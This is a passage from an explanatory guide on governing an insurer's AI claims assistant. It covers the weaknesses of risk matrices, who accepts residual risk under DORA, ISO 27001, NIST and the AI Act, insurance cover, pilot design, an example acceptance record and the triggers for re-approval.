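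**Coarse scales hide differences.** *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems with tables that combine ratings like these. One is that the numbers only show order, so multiplying them has no clear meaning, and a score of 6 doesn't mean a risk is twice as bad as one scored 3.

A risk matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. Krisper compares a leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour with a leak of ten pounds once a week. The first loses 52.5 pounds a week, but a US military standard's matrix would rate the second higher because each spill is larger.

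The insurer's table has the same weakness. In the original design, an unjustified refund and the exposure of many customers' medical reports both score 3. Zero retention could greatly reduce how many reports an intruder finds at the provider, but T8 stays at 3 because its likelihood was already low and its impact is still high.

In MATRA's case study, eight of the nine harms have high impact, so only likelihood can separate those eight. In the healthcare study, 13 of the 15 attack branches score exactly 7.5. The paper's defence is that the scores are mainly for comparing controls and that the trees show where the branches differ. That is fair, but a manager who sees only the scores will miss those differences.

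These problems also occur outside AI. JPT, an oil industry journal, summarises a review of 30 papers that recommend and use risk matrices, and notes that some of the flaws can be corrected and others are harder to fix. Krisper would replace the matrices with numerical methods, but admits that those can also leave out important factors. A coarse rating is good enough for the insurer to sort the list, but it should make an estimate in money for expensive or close decisions.

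**Rare losses can be very large.** A 1-in-200 chance each year of losing €3.2 million averages €16,000 a year, the same as the misdirected medical reports. The insurer might absorb the reports as a running cost, but the large loss could threaten a whole department. A loss exceedance curve shows this difference. FAIR also lets analysts choose a distribution with a "fat tail", in which very large losses are rare but possible.

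The insurer does not have 200 years of data on AI providers, so its estimate of a 1-in-200-year loss is mostly judgement. The Open Group warns that considering only the worst case ignores probability. Reporting only the average is also a mistake, because it leaves out the rare, severe losses. The team should give the head of claims both the average and the 1-in-200-year estimate, and state what the latter is based on.

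### Rating a breach of a residency rule

Likelihood ratings don't suit some residency breaches. If the insurer has promised a corporate client that claims data will stay in Germany, but the assistant sends every request to the US, the insurer breaks its promise every time. Before scoring the risk, the team should record whether the insurer meets each legal or contractual duty, with "unclear" as a possible answer. A low risk score doesn't make a breach lawful, so if the insurer doesn't meet a duty, it has to change the system or renegotiate the promise.

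The team can still rate uncertain events that affect compliance with the rule. A provider might change its routing by mistake, but a nightly check would limit the breach to about a day's requests. A court might annul the EU-US Data Privacy Framework and remove the legal basis for a transfer that is lawful today. If a breach is already happening, the team can use FAIR to treat it as certain and estimate the chance and cost of a regulator's response as a secondary loss.

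That estimate has a serious gap because FAIR counts only the company's own losses, and only once somebody has observed them. An unlawful transfer that nobody notices therefore adds nothing to the estimate, and a leaked medical report counts only to the extent that the reaction of the patient or someone else costs the insurer money. The insurer can use the figure to budget for fines, but its threat model should list the legal position and the harm to customers separately.

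## Who accepts the remaining risk, and when does the approval lapse?

The insurer's team has rated the threats and chosen its controls, so someone now has to decide whether the assistant may run with the risk that remains. Many companies call this step "CISO sign-off". The phrase is ambiguous, because the signature of the chief information security officer could stand for any of these acts:

- attesting that the assessment is sound, meaning that the diagram matches the real system, the tests took place and the ratings follow from them
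- recommending that the company run the system, change it or drop it
- accepting the risk, which means deciding on the company's behalf to run the system and answering for the result

A CISO can honestly attest that the assessment of a system is sound even if nobody should run the system. Suppose the insurer's form has a single line for the CISO's signature, and a customer later receives a stranger's medical report. The head of claims will say that security approved the assistant, the CISO will say that security only checked the paperwork, and both may be sincere.

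The form should therefore have a separate line for each act. At the insurer, the CISO attests and recommends, and the head of claims, who owns the risk, accepts it. If the CISO's own team built some of the controls, internal audit or an outside tester should check those controls.

An attestation also needs a list of controls to measure the system against. NIST plans "overlays" that select and adapt controls from its SP 800-53 security catalogue for particular kinds of AI system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses: language-model assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026, after an executive order told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

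The overlays are still largely in development. NIST's project page lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026, but no overlay for a single agent like the claims assistant. For now, the CISO has to choose a baseline, such as the insurer's existing controls plus OWASP's two lists, and name it in the attestation.

### What the rules require

Under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, risk owners must approve the plan for treating the risks and accept the risk that remains. The standard doesn't reserve this role for the CISO, so the head of claims is a natural choice of risk owner.

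NIST's SP 800-37, written for US federal agencies, requires a senior "authorizing official" to decide whether an agency may run a system. The official first reads the security plan, the assessment report and a list of unresolved weaknesses with deadlines. The official can delegate much of the preparation but not the acceptance of risk. A company can adopt this rule without the rest of the framework, since it prevents a busy executive from passing the decision to whoever is available.

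The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) does bind the insurer. Article 5 gives a financial company's management body "ultimate responsibility" for managing its information and communication technology (ICT) risks, as Florence School of Banking and Finance's *Digital operational resilience starts at the top* explains. DORA's chapter on *ICT risk management* also requires that body to define, approve and oversee the arrangements for managing those risks. At a German insurer, this body is usually the management board rather than the supervisory board.

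Few-Wiegratz (2026), in *DORA Management Body Requirements*, counts nine duties that the management body can't delegate. Authorities may also penalise individual members for a breach, subject to conditions in national law.

The board doesn't have to accept every risk itself. The European Union's technical standard under DORA requires a company to approve a risk tolerance level and assign responsibility for accepting residual risks above it. The company must also keep an inventory of accepted risks, with a justification for each, and review them at least once a year. The standard doesn't specify who should accept the risks, but a board with ultimate responsibility would be unwise to give the role to a middle manager.

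The European Union's (2024) rules for cloud companies and certain other digital businesses are more explicit. Management bodies must accept the residual risks themselves, unless accountable people with the authority to manage those risks accept them and management gets adequate reports.

The European Commission's text of *Article 9* of the EU's AI Act requires the residual risk from each hazard in a high-risk system, and the overall residual risk, to be "judged to be acceptable". It doesn't specify which person makes that judgement. The article covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so harm to a customer can count, but the insurer's own losses don't.

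These duties don't apply yet. Under the European Union's amending law of July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A company's system already in service by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly.

The claims assistant is probably not high-risk, because Annex III's insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, not drafting claims letters. If the insurer later used the system to price health policies, it would have to reassess that classification. The insurer would also probably count as the "provider" under the Act, because it developed the assistant and put it into service, even though it rents the model.

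New York's rules for financial companies involve the CISO most directly. The company's highest-ranking executive and its CISO must both sign a yearly filing, according to the text in myctrl.tools' *500.17(b)(2)*. They must either certify the company's material compliance for the previous year or acknowledge noncompliance, list the sections it failed to meet and give a timetable for fixing the failures, according to JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?*. The filing is due by 15 April. Companies must keep the supporting documents for five years, according to Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*.

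In such a filing, a company attests to facts but doesn't accept the risk of any particular system, and it could comply fully while running an assistant that its board would find too dangerous. The governance section, *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 500.4*, similarly separates the CISO's role of reporting on material cybersecurity issues from the senior governing body's role of overseeing how the company manages the risk.

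| Rule | Who acts | What they do | Does it bind the insurer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Risk owners | Accept residual risk | Only if it adopts the standard |
| NIST SP 800-37 | Authorizing official | Accepts risk and permits operation | No |
| DORA and its technical standard | Management body, and people it assigns | Bear ultimate responsibility; accept risks above tolerance | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Provider of a high-risk system | Ensures that residual risk is acceptable | Probably not |
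| New York financial rules | Top executive and CISO | Attest to compliance or admit noncompliance | Only if New York regulates it |

None of these rules makes the CISO the automatic owner of every security risk.

### Should the CISO have a veto?

Some people in security want the CISO to have more power over AI. In *AI at the Crossroads*, Gentile argues that security must lead because organisations will otherwise run into risks they can't contain. Gentile runs a company that builds security programmes, so this isn't a neutral view, but there is a decent argument for it. The head of claims gains from faster letters, while customers suffer much of the harm from a leaked medical report, so someone without a productivity target should be able to stop a bad decision.

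The CISO's incentives are skewed too. People will blame the CISO for a leak but are unlikely to credit the CISO for an assistant that saves every handler an hour a day, so a CISO with a veto may refuse too much. The head of claims may also stop thinking about security, expecting the CISO to say no if anything is wrong.

People also bypass reviews that take too long. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes Amazon Web Services' interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some organisations put work that takes days through reviews designed for six-month IT programmes, and some teams stop asking for approval when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it. Amazon sells AI services and has an interest in faster approvals, but the finding seems plausible. A handler who pastes claims into a private chatbot account creates a worse problem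 than the assistant would.

Sorting projects before reviewing them can save time. Markovic reports that the bank Bradesco uses a classification tree that sorts projects by whether they involve personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination leads to a risk level and a set of controls. With a similar tree, the insurer could approve a tool that rewrites its public web pages within a day, while giving the claims assistant a full review.

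For the assistant, the CISO should be able to refuse to attest, take a disagreement to the management board, and switch the system off in an emergency. A refusal matters because the head of claims would then have to accept the risk on a record that shows the CISO's objection. An emergency stop should last perhaps five working days unless the board extends it, which is enough time to prevent harm without giving the CISO a permanent veto.

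### Who gets the blame

Companies often hold the CISO responsible for things the CISO doesn't control. *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* (Erwin, 2026) cites a survey by Fastly, the cloud company where Erwin is CISO. In the survey, the CISO is ultimately accountable for a breach in 73% of organisations, but only 43% say ownership is clear, and another 43% say it isn't.

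Half of the "AI-first" organisations in the survey lack clear accountability structures, compared with 23% of the others. They also report incident costs 135% higher. Unclear ownership may not be the reason, since companies that use more AI also have more systems exposed to attack.

Who owns AI governance depends a lot on company size. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey of 514 CISOs by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. At companies with revenue under $1 billion, the CISO is the most common owner, at 26%. The CISO's share falls to 11% at companies with revenue of $1–10 billion and to 7% at larger ones. In the $1–10 billion group, the chief information officer is the most common owner, at 38%.

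Respondents at those largest companies name a chief AI officer or head of AI slightly more often than the chief information officer, by 22% to 18%. There were only 73 of them, so the gap is about three people. Between 15% and 19% of CISOs, depending on company size, say that no single executive is accountable. An executive can own AI policy without accepting the risk of each system, so these figures don't show how many systems lack a risk owner. But the CISO of a medium-sized insurer could easily end up writing the AI policy, assessing the assistant and taking the blame for it.

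Other executives are in the same position as CISOs. Two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers in an IBM study say they are accountable for AI systems they don't fully control (Davison, 2026, *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales*). TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) reports that experts think a CISO's authority must match their accountability. Deloitte similarly recommends clear decision rights and named owners.

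The best-known case on a CISO's personal liability ended without a verdict. In October 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. Hackers had used SolarWinds' software updates to get into its customers' networks. In July 2024, the court threw out most of the SEC's allegations but let a narrow set of fraud claims against Brown over certain security disclosures go ahead, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025).

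On 20 November 2025, the SEC and the defendants agreed to dismiss the case with prejudice, so the SEC can't bring the same claims again. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC says the decision "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case", so CISOs shouldn't treat the dismissal as immunity.

The surviving claims concerned statements to investors, not a decision to accept a risk. A CISO who signs that a control works without checking it is therefore in more danger than one who records that it doesn't work.

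Erwin accepts that CISOs should answer for decisions within their remit, but wants boards to ask whether the company gave the CISO what they needed to fix a known risk, and who accepted the risk if the fix had to wait. In the Fastly survey, 94% of organisations were changing their policies on CISO liability. Some of those changes only add legal protection, which Erwin notes does not fix security weaknesses.

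It seems fair to hold the CISO liable for a false or careless attestation, and the risk owner responsible for the decision to proceed. If the CISO warned that handlers would miss errors and the head of claims accepted that risk in writing, the CISO is not at fault for the next missed error.

### Choosing what to do with a risk

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that a company is willing to take to get what it wants. Risk tolerance turns this into limits that staff can apply. The insurer's board might set these:

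| Residual risk | Who may accept it |
|---|---|
| Score of 4 or less, and a 1-in-200-year loss below €1 million | Head of claims |
| Score of 6, or a 1-in-200-year loss of €1 million or more | Management board |
| Score of 9 | Nobody, so the team must reduce or avoid it |

The limit in euros catches rare but large losses that have low scores. An intruder reading requests at the provider (T8) scores only 3, but if the team estimates a 1-in-200-year loss of €3.2 million, the board has to decide whether to accept the risk.

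A confident but wrong statement about insurance cover (T5) scores 6, so it needs a decision from the board too, unless the team changes the system. It has four options:

- Accept: the board signs for the risk as it stands.
- Reduce: the draft window shows the relevant policy clause beside every statement about cover, so that handlers catch more mistakes.
- Transfer: liability insurance pays some of the customers' claims.
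- Avoid: handlers write letters about cover themselves.

The head of claims might choose to avoid most of the risk by having the handler pick one of three letter types before asking for a draft: an acknowledgement, a status update or a request for documents. Some risk would remain, because the model could still include a sentence about cover in a status update. If the likelihood falls from high to moderate, the score falls to 4 and the head of claims can accept the remaining risk. The insurer would lose some of the time savings but could approve the system now.

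Escalation should also have a deadline. If the board doesn't decide on T8 within, say, 30 days, the assistant should stay off. Otherwise the insurer will have accepted the risk without anyone signing for it.

### What insurance covers

Insurance pays only for the losses the policy covers, and it can't retrieve a leaked medical report. Under DORA, the insurer also remains fully responsible for its use of an outside ICT provider, so even a generous liability clause in the provider's contract doesn't transfer its legal duties.

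Insurance policies now differ widely on AI. Hinton reports that Beazley has confirmed that its cyber and technology liability policies cover AI. QBE has introduced sublimits for "LLM-jacking", in which criminals use stolen keys to run AI at the victim's expense. A sublimit caps one type of loss below the policy's overall limit. If a policy covered €5 million in total but only €250,000 for stolen keys, a company with a €400,000 bill from stolen keys would pay at least €150,000 itself.

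Other policies exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording for many US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. A company therefore can't tell from a policy's name whether it is covered. The claims insurer should ask its own insurer in writing about the specific threats on its list. For example, it could ask whether the policy pays when a hostile email deceives the assistant and a handler approves the refund, even though nobody broke into any system.

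The company's answers on its insurance application also matter. Suppose it states that a person approves every payment, then turns on automatic refunds a year later. German insurance law lets an insurer reduce or refuse a payout in some cases where a customer increased the risk without telling the insurer. Whoever approves a new power for the assistant should therefore check the policy first.

### What nobody at the company can accept

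Executives and boards can't make an unlawful system lawful by accepting its risk. Since 2 December 2026, for example, the AI Act has banned using AI to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban can also cover supplying a system that wasn't intended to make such images, if it could foreseeably make them and the safeguards are inadequate.

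For the claims assistant, data protection law matters more. The insurer can't accept a transfer to the US that has no legal basis, because it can't waive its customers' rights for them. Under the GDPR, if the impact assessment shows a high risk to people that the company can't sufficiently reduce, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority has up to eight weeks to respond, or fourteen in complex cases, so a team that discovers a week before launch that it must consult will have to delay the launch.

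Nobody can accept a design that breaks the law every time it runs, but the GDPR requires appropriate security, not perfect security. An occasional letter misdirected by a clerk or machine may be a data breach, yet the head of claims can accept a small chance of one once the controls are appropriate.

### From pilot to production

More than 30 CISOs met weekly in 2026 to work out how to govern AI agents, according to *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI* (Damore, 2026). The public result, CyberRisk Alliance's *Agentic AI Executive Reporting Toolkit* (2026), came out in July and includes a 90-day plan. In the first month, a company lists its AI uses and defines risk tiers. In the second, it sets up logging and access rules and begins controlled pilots. In the third, it reviews the pilots, approves the first production uses and rehearses an incident.

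The toolkit also recommends stronger approval, monitoring and rollback as an agent's autonomy grows. This is sensible, but the plan leaves little time for pilots. A pilot that starts on day 50 may have only a few weeks of results by the time of the production decision.

The insurer could go through these phases:

| Phase | Users | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Project team, using old claims | Write drafts that nobody sends |
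| Pilot | 10 handlers | Write drafts for handlers to check |
| Limited production | 50 handlers | Also propose refunds of up to €100 |
| Full production | 200 handlers | The same |

DORA's technical standard normally allows test environments to store production data only if it has been anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised, so the team can't copy the claims database into the test system as it is. Exceptions need approval and apply only to specific tests for limited periods.

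The team should set the pass marks before each phase starts, as Article 9 of the AI Act requires for tests of high-risk systems. For example, the team might require that at most 5% of drafts contain a factual error and that handlers catch at least 90% of planted errors. A team that sees the results first will be tempted to choose a pass mark its system has already met.

Even a pilot with no failures cannot rule out rare ones. If ten handlers each process 30 cases a day for 20 working days, the pilot covers 6,000 cases. If none fail, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 6,000, at 95% confidence. In full production, two hundred handlers would process 6,000 cases every day, so there could still be up to about three failures a day on average.

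The pilot probably won't show whether the new claim-number check prevents drafts that contain another customer's details (T3). The team estimated that the original design would produce 40 of these a year. At that rate, a month with ten handlers would produce an average of 0.16, so the pilot will most likely produce none even if the check doesn't work. The team should test the check directly by setting up fictional customers with identical names and trying to get the wrong file.

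Markovic reports that Amazon's interviewers compare this gradual approach to probation for a new hire. The comparison is useful but limited, because a new hire is still the same person after probation, while the provider can replace the model with a version that has not been through a similar trial period.

### The acceptance record

After the pilot, the insurer might write the following record. All its details are invented.

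| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Claims assistant, version 1.3 |
| Model | One pinned snapshot on the provider's European endpoint, with zero data retention |
| Approved use | Drafts of acknowledgements, status updates and document requests; refund proposals up to €100 |
| Not approved | Letters about cover, automatic refunds, sending email, access to shared drives |
| Users | 50 handlers from 1 February 2027; all 200 from 1 April if the conditions hold |
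| Evidence | Threat model, attack tests, pilot results, data protection impact assessment, transfer assessment |
| Unknown | How often the provider changes its filters; how many hostile emails will arrive |
| Legal position | Legal department confirms a basis for the data transfer; no need to consult the authority |
| Conditions | Handlers catch 90% of planted errors each month; region and retention checks pass every night; model tests pass every week |
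| Emergency stop | CISO or claims duty manager, at any hour |
| Expiry | 31 July 2027, the day the model snapshot retires, or the day a condition fails, whichever comes first |

The ratings again use the 1-to-9 scale. "Before" means the original design, with its €100 limit but without the later controls.

| Threat | Before | Controls the approval relies on | After | Reason for accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
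| T1: unjustified refund | 3 | Handler approves; account on file; 50 a day | 1 | Small, capped loss |
| T2: forged sender | 6 | Sender check; medical documents only through the portal | 3 | Letters by post carry a similar risk |
| T3: wrong customer's file | 6 | Software compares claim numbers | 3 | Check passed every planted test |
| T4: doctored invoice | 4 | None that stops it | 4 | Handlers already face false invoices; monthly sample of settlements |
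| T5: wrong statement about cover | 6 | Three letter types only; handler checks | 4 | Handlers write the riskiest letters |
| T6: flood of emails | 3 | Daily spending cap; size limit | 2 | Handlers can work without the assistant |
| T7: untraceable refund | 4 | Log names handler and assistant; stored context | 2 | Auditors can reconstruct each payment |
| T8: intruder at the provider | 3 | Less data sent; zero retention | 3 | In-house model did worse on old claims |
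| T9: model changes or retires | 6 | Pinned snapshot; weekly tests; manual fallback | 3 | Notice period is long enough to test a successor |

Each person signs for something different:

- The claims IT manager, as system owner, confirms that the description matches the running system.
- The CISO attests that the assessment is sound and recommends approval for six months.
- The head of claims accepts every risk except T8.
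- The management board accepts T8 and the overall risk.

The data protection officer's advice goes in an annex. The board signs for the overall risk because nine risks that are each tolerable may together be more than the company wants to accept. For instance, one dishonest repair firm could exploit both the doctored invoices and the refunds.

The reasons column is the most useful part at the next review. DORA's technical standard requires the reviewer to check whether the reasons for accepting each risk are still valid. The board accepted T8 because an in-house model did worse on old claims. If a better open-weight model comes out in May, that reason may no longer hold, even though the score is still 3.

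The record also makes it easier to disagree. A reviewer might reasonably doubt that letters by post carry a similar risk to T2, since a thief can send a thousand emails for the price of one stamp. From a bare score of 3, the reviewer could not have seen that the two risks were assumed to be similar.

### What reopens the approval

A yearly review is DORA's minimum, but the assistant can change a great deal in a year. The insurer should also reopen the approval when something it relied on changes:

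| What changes | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model | New snapshot, or a sudden shift in test results | Repeat quality and attack tests; head of claims accepts the affected risks again |
| Tool | The assistant gains the power to close claims | New diagram, access review and approval |
| Data source | Connection to a shared drive | Check permissions and who can write to it |
| User group | Customers start chatting with the assistant directly | Full new approval, because attackers would see every answer at once |
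| Law or contract | A court annuls the legal basis for transfers, or the provider changes its retention terms | Stop sending data until the legal department confirms the new position |
| Incident | First unjustified refund | Switch off refund proposals the same day, investigate, then decide again |
| Staffing | The insurer cuts the number of handlers | Check that the manual fallback still works |

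Some changes are too small to need a new approval. If a developer corrects a spelling mistake in the assistant's instructions, the automatic tests are enough. If a company sends every spelling mistake to the board, developers will soon stop reporting them.

DORA's technical standard requires the people who approve a change, even a small one, to be independent of those who request and make it. The company must also plan how to abort a change or recover from a failed one. In an emergency, staff can act first, but they have to document and reassess the change afterwards. For example, if the CISO's team urgently blocks a tool, someone still needs to check later whether the block should stay and whether it broke anything.

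The insurer can't rely on the provider to announce every change to the model or its filters, so it could run the same 200 old cases through the assistant every week and check the results against known answers. Suppose the assistant normally gets 5% of them wrong, or about 10 cases. If errors are independent and an alarm is set to go off at 17 or more errors, there will be a false alarm about one week in 40. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the alarm will go off about four weeks in five. A smaller increase could go unnoticed for months, so the team should also plot the weekly results and look for a trend.

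Rollback is harder with a rented model than with the insurer's own software. The team can restore last week's instructions or remove a tool in minutes, but it can go back to an older model only while the provider still offers it. Rollback also can't undo letters that customers have already read, so the team should keep a list of affected claims so it can send corrections. This is another reason to record the model version with every draft.

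The last fallback is for handlers to write the letters themselves, but the insurer can lose it by letting staff numbers fall, even if the assistant doesn't change. If the assistant saves a fifth of the handlers' time, 160 people can do the work of 200. If the insurer then doesn't replace the next 40 who leave, switching off the assistant would leave a fifth of the work undone every day, and managers would be under pressure to keep an unsafe system running. The low impact rating for T9 depends on those 40 people, so the head of claims should treat the staffing decision as a change to the system.

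An expiry date in a document is easy to overlook, so the insurer can enforce it by setting its identity server to stop issuing access tokens to the assistant after 31 July. The system owner should get a warning two months earlier, which leaves time to test a newer model. Extending the date in the server should require the same signatures as the original approval.
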